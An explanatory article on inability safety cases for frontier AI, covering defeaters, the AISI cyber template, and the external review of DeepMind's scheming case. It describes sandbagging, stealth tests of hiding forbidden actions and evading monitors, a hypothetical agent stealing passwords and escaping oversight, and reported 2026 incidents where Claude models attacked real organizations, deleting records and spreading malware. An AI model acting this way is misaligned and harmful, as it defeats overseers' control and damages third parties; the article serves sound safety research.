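# Defeaters of inability arguments: the doubts raised when tests are used to show that a frontier AI model cannot cause a given harm

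## What is an inability argument, and what counts as a defeater?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice took hold in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where engineers had long tried to show that systems were safe by following fixed design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and 1980s cast doubt on that approach, because a company could follow every rule without examining its system as a whole. Safety cases are now common in nuclear power and aviation, and since about 2024 researchers and AI companies have been working out how to write them for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

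An inability argument is the simplest argument that a frontier AI model is safe. Its conclusion is that the model could not cause a given harm, even without safeguards, because it lacks the ability. The evidence is mostly tests that the model failed. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim in the argument, the evidence for that claim, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. Reviewers and the people who wrote the arguments have both raised many defeaters.

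In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) list four things that a safety case must contain: objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Good test results are not enough, because someone must also explain why they show that the system is safe. The burden of proof is on the developer, and the reader presumes that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. Buhl and colleagues also report the criticism that safety cases can create false assurance. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

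### The five steps

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out a standard structure for inability arguments. It has five steps.

1. A red team (people whose job is to attack a system and find its weaknesses) lists the routes by which users, or the model itself, could cause the harm if nothing restricted them.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks, which people can test safely and which stand in for the dangerous activity. A model that cannot do the proxy tasks should also be unable to follow the routes.
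3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on chosen data, such as demonstrations by people.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability that the model has. The general name for this work is elicitation, and it also covers prompting, tools and repeated attempts.
5. The model stays unable for as long as it is in use, although it may learn from its users and people may modify it.

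In one example, the harm is a biological weapon, the route is a terrorist asking a chatbot for detailed instructions, and the proxy task is to answer more than half of a set of questions about bioweapon development correctly. In another, the harm is a model surviving on the internet by itself and accumulating money, and the proxy task is to use a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs. Both proxy tasks are a long way from the harm, and step 2 is the claim that failing the task nonetheless shows the model cannot cause the harm.

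Steps 3 and 4 are there because a model's failure on a test is harder to interpret than its success. A developer can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to succeed. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have prompted it badly, or it may be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Clymer and colleagues proposed training the model on the task directly and checking whether it still fails. They called training on human demonstrations the gold standard for this purpose, but admitted that the assumptions behind it were not well understood.

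They also require the red team in step 1 to be "sufficiently competitive" with the attackers it stands in for, because it will miss some routes, and outsiders looking for new ones may be numerous and motivated. Someone may also build better scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. Since it is hard to establish that a red team is competitive enough, the fallback is a margin of safety. If the model fails even on much easier versions of the task, a modest improvement after release should not let it succeed at the real one.

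Other safety arguments can apply to a model that is able to cause the harm. Clymer and colleagues compare the different kinds of argument to reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant, who could not steal it under any conditions. In a control argument, the robber is in jail, and safety likewise depends on restrictions around the model, such as monitoring. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber could steal the diamond but does not, and safety depends on evidence that the model behaves well whether or not anyone restrains it.

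### Claims, arguments and evidence

Hidden assumptions are easy to miss when the five steps are written in prose, so safety engineers often draw their arguments as trees. One common notation is called Claims Arguments Evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses it for an inability argument about cyberattacks.

A claim is a statement about the world. Claims near the top of the tree are broad, such as the claim that the model gives cyberattackers no uplift. Uplift is how much better a person does a harmful task with the model than without it, and nobody can check that claim directly. Claims at the bottom are narrow enough that a piece of evidence can settle them. Arguments connect the broad claims to the narrow ones, and Goemans and colleagues rely mainly on two kinds. Decomposition splits a claim into parts that together cover it. Substitution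 replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing that can be measured.

One inability claim is that a model is poor at finding vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that an attacker can exploit. Testers cannot try the model on all software, so they substitute a claim they can check, which is that the model fails a particular set of vulnerability-finding tasks. The evidence is a report in which the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice. The apprentice's score is the human baseline, a score from people on the same test that is used to interpret the model's score. The substitution works only if the tasks and the testing conditions resemble the real world. In the notation, this assumption is a side-claim attached to the substitution step, and it needs its own support.

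Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, recommend that the claim about what somebody measured be kept separate from the claim about what the measurement means at the bottom of the tree. They use an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in planes back from combat and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The counts were accurate, but people were about to conclude wrongly that the armor should go on the fuselage. The counts covered only planes that had survived. Planes with heavy engine damage had not come home, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armor where there were no holes. A low score on a vulnerability test can also be accurate but misleading.

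### Three kinds of defeater

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, took their account of doubt from the theory of argument. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin had argued in 1958 that most practical arguments are compelling but not conclusive. They have the form "if this evidence, then usually this claim, unless R, S, T and so on". The exceptions R, S and T are the defeaters. The list ends with "and so on" because nobody can ever know that it is complete.

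In Toulmin's example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is a British citizen. Goodenough and colleagues use this argument to distinguish three ways an argument can fail.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. If Harry has renounced British citizenship, the conclusion is false, wherever he was born. In the vulnerability example, a security firm might announce that it had used the same model to find dozens of serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. That would rebut the claim that the model is poor at finding vulnerabilities, whatever its test scores.

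An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. For example, Harry may have been born in London. When the evidence is a model's test results, the grading script may have marked correct solutions as wrong, or the testers may have run an earlier version than the one up for release. Goodenough and colleagues list both faults among the typical doubts about ordinary software tests.

An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference drawn from the evidence, not the evidence itself. Harry was born in Bermuda, but both his parents were foreigners with no legal settlement there, and in that case birth alone does not confer citizenship. Likewise, a model's low score may be genuine but fail to show inability, because the tasks were puzzles unlike real software, the testers withheld tools that any attacker would supply, or the model deliberately underperformed (sandbagging).

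How a defeater is classified depends partly on how the author words the evidence. Sandbagging undercuts the step from "the model scored 12%" to a lack of ability, but if the evidence is worded as "the model cannot do these tasks", sandbagging undermines the evidence itself. The narrower wording is better practice because it keeps the doubtful step explicit.

Only a rebutting defeater shows that the model has the ability. With the other kinds of defeater, Harry may still be a British citizen and the model may still be unable to cause the harm. Developers can truthfully reply to most doubts of this sort that nobody has shown their model to be dangerous. That reply does not help them in a safety case, because the reader presumes danger from the start and the defeater has removed the reason to think otherwise.

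### What Assurance 2.0 requires

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and reviewing safety cases that requires a search for defeaters. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) introduced it, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the cyber argument by Goemans and colleagues. The developer first builds a positive case for safety. Developers and outsiders then look for defeaters and try to resolve each one. Finally, someone lists the remaining doubts and judges whether their risk is acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby's standard is that no credible doubt should remain that could change the decision to deploy.

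In the positive case, each reasoning step should be deductive wherever possible, meaning that if the lower claims and the side-claim are true, the claim above them must be true. This moves the uncertainty into the side-claims and the evidence, where reviewers can find it. Evidence never proves a claim deductively, so reviewers have to weigh it.

### How much a failed test shows

Bloomfield and Rushby advise developers to look for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were untrue. In an inability argument, the claim is that the model cannot cause a given harm. A model's failure on a test therefore supports the claim only to the extent that a model capable of causing the harm would have passed.

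Suppose, using invented figures, that before testing there is a 30% chance that a model can do some dangerous task, and that a model that can't do it fails the test 95% of the time and otherwise passes by luck. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 can do the task and 700 can't, and 665 of those 700 fail the test.

If the test is good, an able model fails it only 10% of the time, so 30 of the able models fail. That makes 695 failures in all, so about 4% of the models that fail are able. If the test is poor and an able model fails it 60% of the time, 180 able models fail. The total is then 845, and about 21% of the models that fail are able.

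| Chance that an able model fails | Chance that the model is able, after it has failed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 60% | 21% |
| 95% | 30% |

The last row shows a test that able and unable models fail equally often, so its result is no evidence about whether a model is able. The developer reports "the model failed" in all three rows.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a measure for this, which the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking. It is the logarithm of a ratio: the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Here the ratio is 95 to 10, or 9.5, for the good test and 95 to 60, about 1.6, for the poor one. Bad prompting, missing tools, too few attempts and sandbagging all raise the second number, the chance that a capable model fails the test. Testing that shows less ability than the model has,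 for whatever reason, is commonly called under-elicitation.

Running more tests is of limited help. With the poor test, it would take five failures in a row to bring the chance down from 30% to about 4%, and only if the tests were independent. If the same badly built scaffolding caused all five failures, the last four add almost no evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want additional evidence to be diverse, meaning that the new result should not be predictable from the old one.

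A low final probability can also mislead. If we put the chance that the model can cause the harm at 2% before the poor test, the test lowers it only to about 1.3%, so nearly all of the reassurance comes from the starting estimate. Bloomfield and Rushby separate confidence in a claim from the support that the evidence gives it, and an inability argument that rests on test results needs that support.

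### Searching for doubts and accepting what is left

Barrett and colleagues argue that searching for defeaters has to be an explicit duty because a developer writing a safety case for its own model is engaged in motivated reasoning. Its main aim is to show that the model is safe, and finding out whether it is safe comes second. They recommend bringing in outsiders whose stated goal is to find flaws in the argument.

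In this method, a claim with an open defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that rests on it, up to the top of the tree. An unsupported claim may still be true, because removing one reason for a claim does not disprove it.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, describe how a defeater can be resolved. If investigation refutes it, it stays in the file only as commentary. If investigation confirms it, the developer has to change the argument, and possibly the system, or openly accept the flaw as a small residual risk. Until then, the defeater stays active and the case stays open. Their example is a newly installed electric light, which an electrician declares to be in order because the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work. A reviewer objects that this doesn't guarantee the light will work next month. The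 objection holds, so the case needs a new branch about the future. Step 5 of the inability argument is that same branch for an AI model, which people will use and modify for months after it is tested.

Residual doubts are defeaters that remain after review and whose risk somebody has openly assessed and accepted. Bloomfield and Rushby grade doubts by their risk. A doubt is significant if its risk is above the threshold of concern, and the developer may not classify it as residual. A minor doubt is tolerable alone but could add up with others of its kind, so the developer has to keep count (ten might be acceptable, a hundred not). Negligible doubts stay below the threshold even in large numbers. In their summary, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) state that a finished case has no unrefuted defeaters except those identified as residual risks.

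Published inability arguments are seldom this complete. Barrett and colleagues point out that Goemans and colleagues question whether monitoring would catch new kinds of cyberattack in time, but do not settle whether a developer should remove that doubt or accept it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that unresolved defeaters left the outside reviewers unable to assess either the remaining risk or how much confidence the case deserved.

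### Four verdicts

Four verdicts describe the status of a doubt about an argument in this condition. For example, the doubt might be that a set of vulnerability-finding tasks does not resemble real software.

A doubt is *answered* when evidence refutes it. For example, testers might run the model on a large sample of real programs, with tools and effort that match an attacker's, and find that it fails there too. The reasoning must be recorded. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting defeaters, treats the written rationale as most important when someone dismisses a defeater, because it lets reviewers audit the dismissal.

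*Narrowed* means the developer has answered the doubt, but only for a smaller claim. For example, if the tasks predict performance only on web applications, the developer limits its claim of inability to them.

*Conceded* means that the authors admit the doubt and leave it open. Conceding a doubt, such as by listing it under "limitations", does not make it a residual doubt in the sense of Assurance 2.0, which also requires somebody to estimate the risk and accept it.

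*Unaddressed* means that the argument does not deal with the doubt at all, whether or not its authors knew of it.

A tally of these verdicts is not a probability. Goodenough and colleagues record confidence as the number of doubts eliminated out of the total, such as 2/4. They forbid shortening this to 1/2 or reading it as 50%, because the fraction has to show how many doubts remain.

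## Which inability arguments were published, and how were they reviewed?

Two published inability arguments set out their claims node by node, so a reader can see which claim a given doubt applies to. One is the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, which the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) produced in November 2024 for a hypothetical model. The other is Google DeepMind's May 2025 case about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It concerns a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. An outside team reviewed the case in April 2026.

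### The cyber template from top to bottom

Developers make an inability argument whenever they cite a model's failure on tests as a reason to think it is safe. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* presents its template as a proof of concept. The template spells out this implicit argument so that people can find the exact step on which they disagree.

The top-level objective is that the system is safe to deploy, all things considered. Goemans and colleagues leave that objective out of scope and develop only one branch below it, the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Biological weapons and loss of control would need separate branches. They set no numerical threshold for "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to a quantity of risk. They also assume that somebody else has already weighed the model's benefits and decided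 how much risk to accept.

The cyber claim then divides into conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and novel attacks, which use methods nobody has seen yet. Developers can list the conventional attacks and test for them, but they can't do this for novel attacks. For those, the argument requires monitoring of the model and the wider threat landscape, a procedure for revising the safety case when a new risk appears, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. This branch of the inability argument therefore depends on people noticing an attack and stopping it in time, not on evidence that the model lacks an ability.

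On the conventional side, the developer draws up risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. The attackers fall into seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced nation state. The methods include malware development and personalized phishing, and the targets range from hardened national infrastructure to soft targets. The developer has to test at least the easiest risk models, which require the least sophisticated abilities. The authors reason that if the AI model can't help with those, it is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This reasoning assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for an AI model.

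In the one example that Goemans and colleagues follow to the bottom of the tree, a "technical non-expert" wants to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The non-expert might be a data analyst or an engineer, and has up to $1,000 and several weeks. The next tier up, the cybersecurity apprentice, has the same money and time but also one to three years of professional experience. The developer has to show that the model cannot raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level.

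The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a "flag", usually a random string hidden in a target system. A computer can grade each attempt by checking whether the solver found the flag. One set of tasks covers finding vulnerabilities and another covers exploiting them. For each set, the developer decides which scores correspond to the different tiers of attacker. Ideally, these scores come from an experiment in which real non-experts and apprentices attempt the tasks using only internet search. Experts can also estimate how each group would do. The paper acknowledges that volunteers in a study may not have the same motivation or practical constraints as real attackers.

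Next the developer chooses how to run the tests. In a human uplift experiment, people attempt the tasks with the model's help through a chat window. In an automated test, the model attempts them as an agent, alone or with hints from an evaluator. Automated tests matter because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent around the model, and that agent might do better than the attacker could by chatting with the model.

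The results come at the bottom, along with the supporting claims that no serious errors affected them and that the testers brought out the model's full ability. The second claim fails if the model is sandbagging or if the testers do not try hard enough, which the authors call prosaic underelicitation. The effort required depends on the attacker. At the most demanding standard, testers keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings little gain.

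### The template's own list of doubts

Goemans and colleagues attached eight numbered defeaters to this structure. The first digit gives the level of the tree at which the doubt arises.

| Label | Doubt | What the authors offer |
|---|---|---|
| D2.1 | Novel attacks do harm before monitoring can catch them | Not worked out |
| D2.2 | Developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down | Not worked out |
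| D3.1 | Some attack methods are secret, so the risk models miss them | Work with national cybersecurity authorities |
| D5.1 | Evaluators have incentives to pick tasks that the model fails | Outside validation, or a task standard |
| D5.2 | Combined scores do not capture the full range of real ability | Outside validation, or a task standard |
| D8.1 | Attackers keep their improvements to models secret | Cautious thresholds |
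| D8.2 | Attackers have better training data than the testers | Cautious thresholds |
| D8.3 | A sudden jump in ability lets a scheming model defeat fine-tuning | Watch capability trends; otherwise not worked out |

The label D8.2 also covers the separate doubt that fine-tuning might fail to bring out a hidden ability even when attackers have no special data. The paper does not resolve this doubt either. It says that it does not elaborate on the novel-attack and sandbagging doubts, and that a full safety case should.

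The authors don't work out any of the suggestions in the right-hand column in detail. A developer who reads "cautious thresholds" learns that the bar should be lower, but not how much lower. In terms of the four verdicts, the authors conceded all eight doubts. They could hardly have done more without a real model, since answering most of these doubts takes evidence about particular tests on a particular system. The list also leaves out some things that could go wrong. For example, the authors assume without evidence that lack of effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons a test would understate ability.

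The template has had no full outside review, though Goemans and colleagues thank 23 people for comments, including Robin Bloomfield, co-inventor of Assurance 2.0, and Mary Phuong of DeepMind. They also asked for research into which defeaters matter most. Barrett and colleagues took up part of that question in 2025, when they proposed a way to prioritize defeaters and tried it on a fragment of a safety case.

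AISI considers the template's argument good for systems of low enough ability, but expects confidence in it to fall as test scores approach the threshold. Near the threshold, small errors in the tests or in the threshold itself could reverse the conclusion. AISI also expects arguments for more capable systems to still include some inability claims. For instance, a developer that relies on safeguards against misuse still has to argue that the model cannot cause harm on its own initiative.

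### DeepMind's scheming case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a two-part argument that an AI model in a given deployment inside DeepMind could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, meaning that it had goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind considered three threats, in which the model sabotages code, research, or the decisions of the people it advises.

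In the first half, DeepMind argues that such a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have at least basic situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to act without being noticed by overseers. A model with situational awareness knows facts about language models and its own deployment, can use those facts to reach a goal, and looks for more of them.

DeepMind bases the level of stealth on a comparison with employees. It argues that company oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company. If the company oversees its AI at least as closely as its staff, a misaligned model would have to be as stealthy as those rare people to succeed. For situational awareness, DeepMind cites a consensus of experts.

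In its second half, the paper argues from tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks both abilities. Five tests measure stealth. In one, the model has to cover up the traces of a forbidden action, and in another it has to word prohibited content so that a monitoring system misses it. The paper claims that the model does worse than people on these tasks. Eleven tests measure situational awareness, most of them by running the model as an agent on a Linux computer, where it has to notice that it can't finish its task without changing a configuration file. The paper claims that the model fails these tests.

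DeepMind's argument assumes that severe harm requires both abilities, so a model that lacks either one is safe. If that assumption is right, the conclusion would still hold even if DeepMind were wrong about one set of tests. The reviewers doubted that both abilities are necessary, and recommended that DeepMind require the model to lack both.

DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months. The reviewers objected that the company would spend that time trying to improve several of the abilities its models must lack for the case to hold. Situational awareness and the kind of planning that stealth requires both make an agent more useful.

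### How the outside review worked

The review team had six members with experience in system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluation. Some of them had never worked on a safety case before. Bloomfield helped design the method. One round of review took about four person-months.

The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. Phuong clarified the intended top-level claim before the project began, and after that the team worked from what DeepMind had published. The reviewers call their work a first response, and note that if they had worked more closely with DeepMind, they might have rejected the case early, asked for the missing information and started again. DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to the review.

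After about a week of studying the notation and Assurance 2.0, each member read the case and wrote down initial doubts and a judgment on whether it was complete. Members did this alone so that they wouldn't copy each other's views. It was already clear that the case was incomplete, and the pooled notes contained many of the problems that the team later described in detail. Members with more experience of AI and of safety work spotted more of these problems.

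A six-week structured review followed. Two members each searched a separate branch of the tree for defeaters, node by node, and then criticized each other's work. Others looked up the literature that DeepMind cited, or graded the test evidence on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

The reviewers spent much of their effort supplying things they thought DeepMind should have provided. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so they set their own threshold of more than $1 billion of economic damage, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also modelled a deployed AI system as eleven components, including its memory, its tools and the people who approve its actions. By their account, DeepMind's tests covered only one, the language model itself. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about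 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. Some of their objections therefore apply to a version of the case that they partly filled in themselves, and that DeepMind might have filled in differently.

Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case fails to justify its conclusion. This is a weaker claim than saying the harm will happen. One counter-case is that the tests cannot establish that the abilities are absent, another is that DeepMind had no good grounds for relying on human oversight, and the third is that testing a product is never enough without evidence about the organization and processes behind it.

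The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, so the length of their list does not measure how dangerous Gemini 2.5 Pro was. They lacked the time to develop some ideas, such as the objection that DeepMind treats scheming ability as all or nothing when a model might have it in part.

### Twenty defeaters, half of them DeepMind's own

The node-by-node search produced a list of 20 defeaters. The reviewers mark ten of these as doubts DeepMind had already noted. One of the ten appears twice, because the same worry about poor elicitation applies to both sets of tests.

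| Part of the case under attack | Defeaters | Already noted by DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the top-level claim | 1 | 0 |
| Severe harm requires both abilities | 5 | 0 |
| Oversight makes top human-level stealth necessary | 6 | 5 |
| The model lacks that level of stealth | 4 | 3 |
| The model lacks basic situational awareness | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 10 |

DeepMind had been fairly thorough about the weaknesses of its tests and of its comparison with employees. The six defeaters in the first two rows were all new. They concern what the model would need in order to do harm, and if they hold, better tests of stealth and situational awareness would not fix the argument. This is the best evidence in the review that outside reviewers are useful, since a developer that has chosen which abilities to measure has little reason to question that choice.

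DeepMind called the doubts it had listed important, but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that the company considered the remaining risks acceptable. DeepMind gave no estimate of those risks and no reason for accepting them, so these doubts count as conceded rather than residual.

### Did the case support a deployment decision?

How much these gaps matter depends on the purpose of the case, which the reviewers could not determine. DeepMind's safety framework requires an acceptable assessment of a model's dangerous abilities before external deployment, and the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the scheming case, which suggests the case played some part in the release. But a later version of the framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory and its ability levels as illustrative, which fits a research project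 better. The reviewers each wrote down what DeepMind might have wanted from publication, and together they listed 14 purposes, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation.

The reviewers chose to judge DeepMind's case by the standard for a deployment decision. They found important gaps, including no hazard analysis, no target for how much risk to remove, and no proof that the model had not been sandbagging. If DeepMind meant the case as research, it is fairer to read most of these gaps as a list of what a finished case would need.

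The reviewers call the case an excellent example for experimenting with review, thank DeepMind for publishing it, and attribute its shortcomings to the state of the field. They also give real weight to some of the tests as evidence, especially the two on covering tracks and evading a monitor, but their praise does not extend to the case's conclusion.

### An attempt to reuse the case

Engineers in other industries often buy a component that comes with its own safety argument and build on that argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried this with the DeepMind case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Four people spent twelve weeks playing roles at an imaginary company whose robots share a workspace with humans. The company wanted a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for its products.

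DeepMind's case did not transfer to the robotics company, because DeepMind had made its claim for internal use, where it could assume its own oversight, and the company would receive the model without that oversight. The earlier reviewers also read DeepMind's harm threshold as $1 billion, while the robotics company's was $10 million. The new team listed 18 defeaters against its own draft safety case. Eleven targeted the branch inherited from DeepMind, and the team resolved none of those. It planned to delete that branch and changed the decision under review from deploying the agent to investing in better controls.

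Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest that DeepMind's inability argument was always partly a control argument, because it depends on oversight that only an exceptionally stealthy model could evade. The 2024 template's branch on novel attacks also combines inability and control. The suggestion is convincing for the stealth half of DeepMind's argument, but their analysis doesn't independently confirm the first review, because Barrett and Bloomfield took part in both.

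### What other reviewers were able to see

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what an attacker could do with a model anyone can download (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). OpenAI reports that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, did not reach the company's "High" level of ability in either area.

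Before release, OpenAI also invited outsiders to comment on the method, including METR (2025), an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of test runs, and then met the researchers to ask questions. The transcripts came from o4-mini, a different model, on which OpenAI had first tried the method. METR made 17 recommendations, but did not assess the overall abilities of gpt-oss or whether OpenAI should release it. For its own 2025 report on GPT-5, METR ran tests on the model.

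The kinds of defeater a reviewer can find depend on the reviewer's access. The DeepMind reviewers worked from published documents, which set out the reasoning, so they could find undercutting defeaters. They were much less able to discover that the results themselves were wrong. Their list includes some doubts about the results, such as the small number of people behind the human baselines, but DeepMind had disclosed these itself. A reviewer with transcripts can see whether a model failed because of a broken tool or a badly worded instruction. A reviewer needs to be able to run the model to rebut an inability claim directly, by getting the model to do what its developer believes it cannot do.

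## Does the harm require the ability that was tested?

Every inability argument assumes that a given harm cannot happen without a given ability. This assumption, the necessity premise, is a claim about the world that no test of the model can support. It belongs between listing the routes to harm and choosing the proxy tasks, and it's easy to miss because the published results are all about the model.

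Suppose a company argues that its customer-service model could not leak customer records because it cannot write software. The company's tests correctly show that the model can't program. But the company has also given the model a tool for emailing files, and the model could use that tool to leak the records without writing any software.

The same point holds when the ability does matter but isn't the only way to cause harm. Suppose, with invented figures, there is a 30% chance that a model has the ability, in which case it can cause the harm. If it lacks the ability, there is still a 20% chance that it can cause the harm another way. Before testing, the chance that the model can cause the harm is 44% (30% plus 20% of the remaining 70%). A perfect test that finds no ability lowers this to 20%, and further tests of the same ability can't lower it. The necessity premise is true only if that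 20% is actually zero.

### Two disasters that needed no stealth

In its scheming case, DeepMind tests for two abilities and assumes that a model would need each of them to cause severe harm. The premise that a misaligned model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans depends on the claim that employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for this claim. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind's paper contains neither, only a short passage comparing AI systems with employees.

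The reviewers looked for counter-examples and found two disasters that required no stealth. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital put faulty code into use, and its systems sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, losing the firm over $460 million. In both cases, people had access to a system where a single change could do enormous damage, and the ordinary checks did not stop the change.

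Knight's loss was less than half of the $1 billion threshold the reviewers set for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's was well above it. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen.

The reviewers also name a third case, Société Générale, without describing it. The French bank lost €4.9 billion in 2008 on bets that a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had made and hidden behind fictitious trades. The reviewers group this case with the other two as a failure of oversight, but it is the closest to scheming because it is the only one in which somebody deliberately deceived an employer. DeepMind could reply that Kerviel was one of the rare, highly skilled people for whom it makes an exception. But if everyone who gets past the checks counts as highly skilled, no case could count against the premise.

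### Do accidents count against a claim about scheming?

The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital incidents were accidental, while DeepMind's paper is mostly about harm through scheming. Whether these incidents are fair counter-examples depends on which of the paper's claims they are meant to refute.

The headline claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", with no mention of scheming. The text repeatedly limits the argument to severe harm via scheming, and the abstract describes the model more cautiously, as "almost certainly incapable". The reviewers took the broad wording to be intentional, and understood DeepMind to be assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If they are right, accidents that got past oversight are directly relevant, and the CrowdStrike outage is a good reason to reject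 the assumption.

The accidents are also evidence, though weaker, against the narrower claim about scheming. An engineer who wanted to crash 8.5 million computers could have sent out the same file, and the checks that missed the mistake would probably have missed the sabotage. The saboteur would only have needed to make a harmful change look like ordinary work, which takes much less skill than top human-level stealth.

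But companies make huge numbers of changes, and the public hears about the few that end in disaster. A saboteur would have to know in advance which change would get through, or try repeatedly without raising suspicion. We can't judge from two accidents how hard that is. The accidents cast doubt on the level of stealth that DeepMind requires, but a scheming model might still need some stealth.

The reviewers recommend that DeepMind either limit the headline claim to scheming in a particular deployment or add arguments about the other routes to harm. Limiting the claim is easier, but it leaves out harm from mistakes, which DeepMind has elsewhere listed as a separate category of risk. The reviewers point out that DeepMind's safety framework does not cover that category either, so a reader deciding whether the model is safe to deploy would still need an argument about mistakes.

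### How much situational awareness does harm require?

DeepMind cites a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra and a 2024 paper by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann to support the premise that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness. Cotra describes a model that reasons about its training and deployment to deceive its overseers. The reviewers accept this as support for the view that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness, but Cotra does not say in the report how much it requires or how to measure it.

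Ngo, Chan and Mindermann also explain why situational awareness makes deception easier. But they discuss failures that don't require it, such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. DeepMind's paper leaves out this discussion. The headline claim covers such failures, even though an argument about scheming does not address them.

DeepMind cites other papers to show that researchers disagree about what level of situational awareness matters. Two of them mainly measure this awareness and find that it appears to increase with model size. The reviewers conclude that all this literature supports treating situational awareness as a matter of degree that is relevant to safety. It does not support "basic" awareness as the minimum for severe harm. A model could fall short of whatever DeepMind means by "basic" and still have enough awareness for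 some harmful acts.

### What a deployment can supply

A minimum level of ability set for the model alone could also be too high for the system that people use. Instructions, stored memory and search results can give a model information about its surroundings that it would otherwise have to work out. Scaffolding can combine steps that each look harmless, so that no single step raises an alarm. An account with too many permissions gives the model access that it would otherwise need cunning to get.

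The reviewers dispute DeepMind's claim that a model is safe if it lacks either stealth or situational awareness. A stealthy model with no situational awareness might find the facts it needs in its instructions. A model with situational awareness but no stealth might talk employees into relaxing their oversight, or do harm openly with the approval of the people around it. The reviewers therefore want DeepMind to show that the model lacks both.

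That repair would not be enough if some harms require neither ability. The reviewers sketch three such scenarios, each beginning with an employee's mistake. In one, a safety researcher tests an AI agent in an environment with a powerful account and unrestricted internet access. The agent collects passwords, sends them outside the company and sets itself up where the company can no longer oversee it. The reviewers think this would require hacking skill and long-range planning, while stealth and situational awareness would help but not be necessary. In their judgment, all three scenarios are moderately plausible.

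### The test incidents of 2026

In September, three months after the review appeared, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests of its own Claude models had gone wrong in a similar way. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems while working on capture-the-flag challenges against fictional targets. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

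One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. One of those systems leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Yet its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), reports that neither of the two victim organizations it had reached by late July had detected the activity.

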